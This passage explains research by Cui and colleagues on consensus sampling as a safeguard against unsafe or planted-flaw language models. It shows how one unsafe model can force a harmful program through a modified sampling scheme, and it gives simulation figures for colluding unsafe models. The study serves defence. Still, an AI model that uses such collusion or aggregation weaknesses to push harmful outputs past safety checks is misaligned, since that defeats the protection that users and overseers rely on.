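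The result is much worse if the two safe models don't overlap on harmless outputs. Suppose the third model always writes the same harmful program, to which each safe model gives a probability of 0.0001. Every harmless output then has no chance of acceptance, so the harmful program ranks first among the rejected outputs. It also has the highest single probability, so the forced answer is the harmful program whenever the third model has been picked at least once, which happens in 98% of ten-round runs. Ordinary consensus sampling would abstain in 99.9% of runs.

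The experiments simulated unsafe models by altering probability distributions taken from small Qwen models. Cui and colleagues report a "safe rate", the share of runs in which the answer came from a safe model. It doesn't measure how often answers were harmful, because a safe model can write a harmful answer and an unsafe model a harmless one. The table's shares for unsafe models were calculated by subtracting abstentions and answers from safe models from the total.

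| Unsafe models | Consensus: safe source | Consensus: unsafe source | Consensus: abstained | Reliable: safe source | Reliable: unsafe source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Colluding | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The new method returned far more answers from safe models than ordinary consensus sampling did, but also up to about twice as many from unsafe ones. When the unsafe models colluded, they supplied most of the answers that ordinary consensus sampling returned, while a much larger share of the new method's answers came from safe models. The additional answers may be worth the extra risk to a user who needs an answer every time, but for someone worried about a planted flaw, an abstention is usually preferable to an answer from an unsafe model.

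Cui and colleagues add a feedback step that identifies which model gave a harmful output the highest probability and excludes that model from similar tasks. The step identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy in the simulations, but it works only after someone has recognized the output as harmful.
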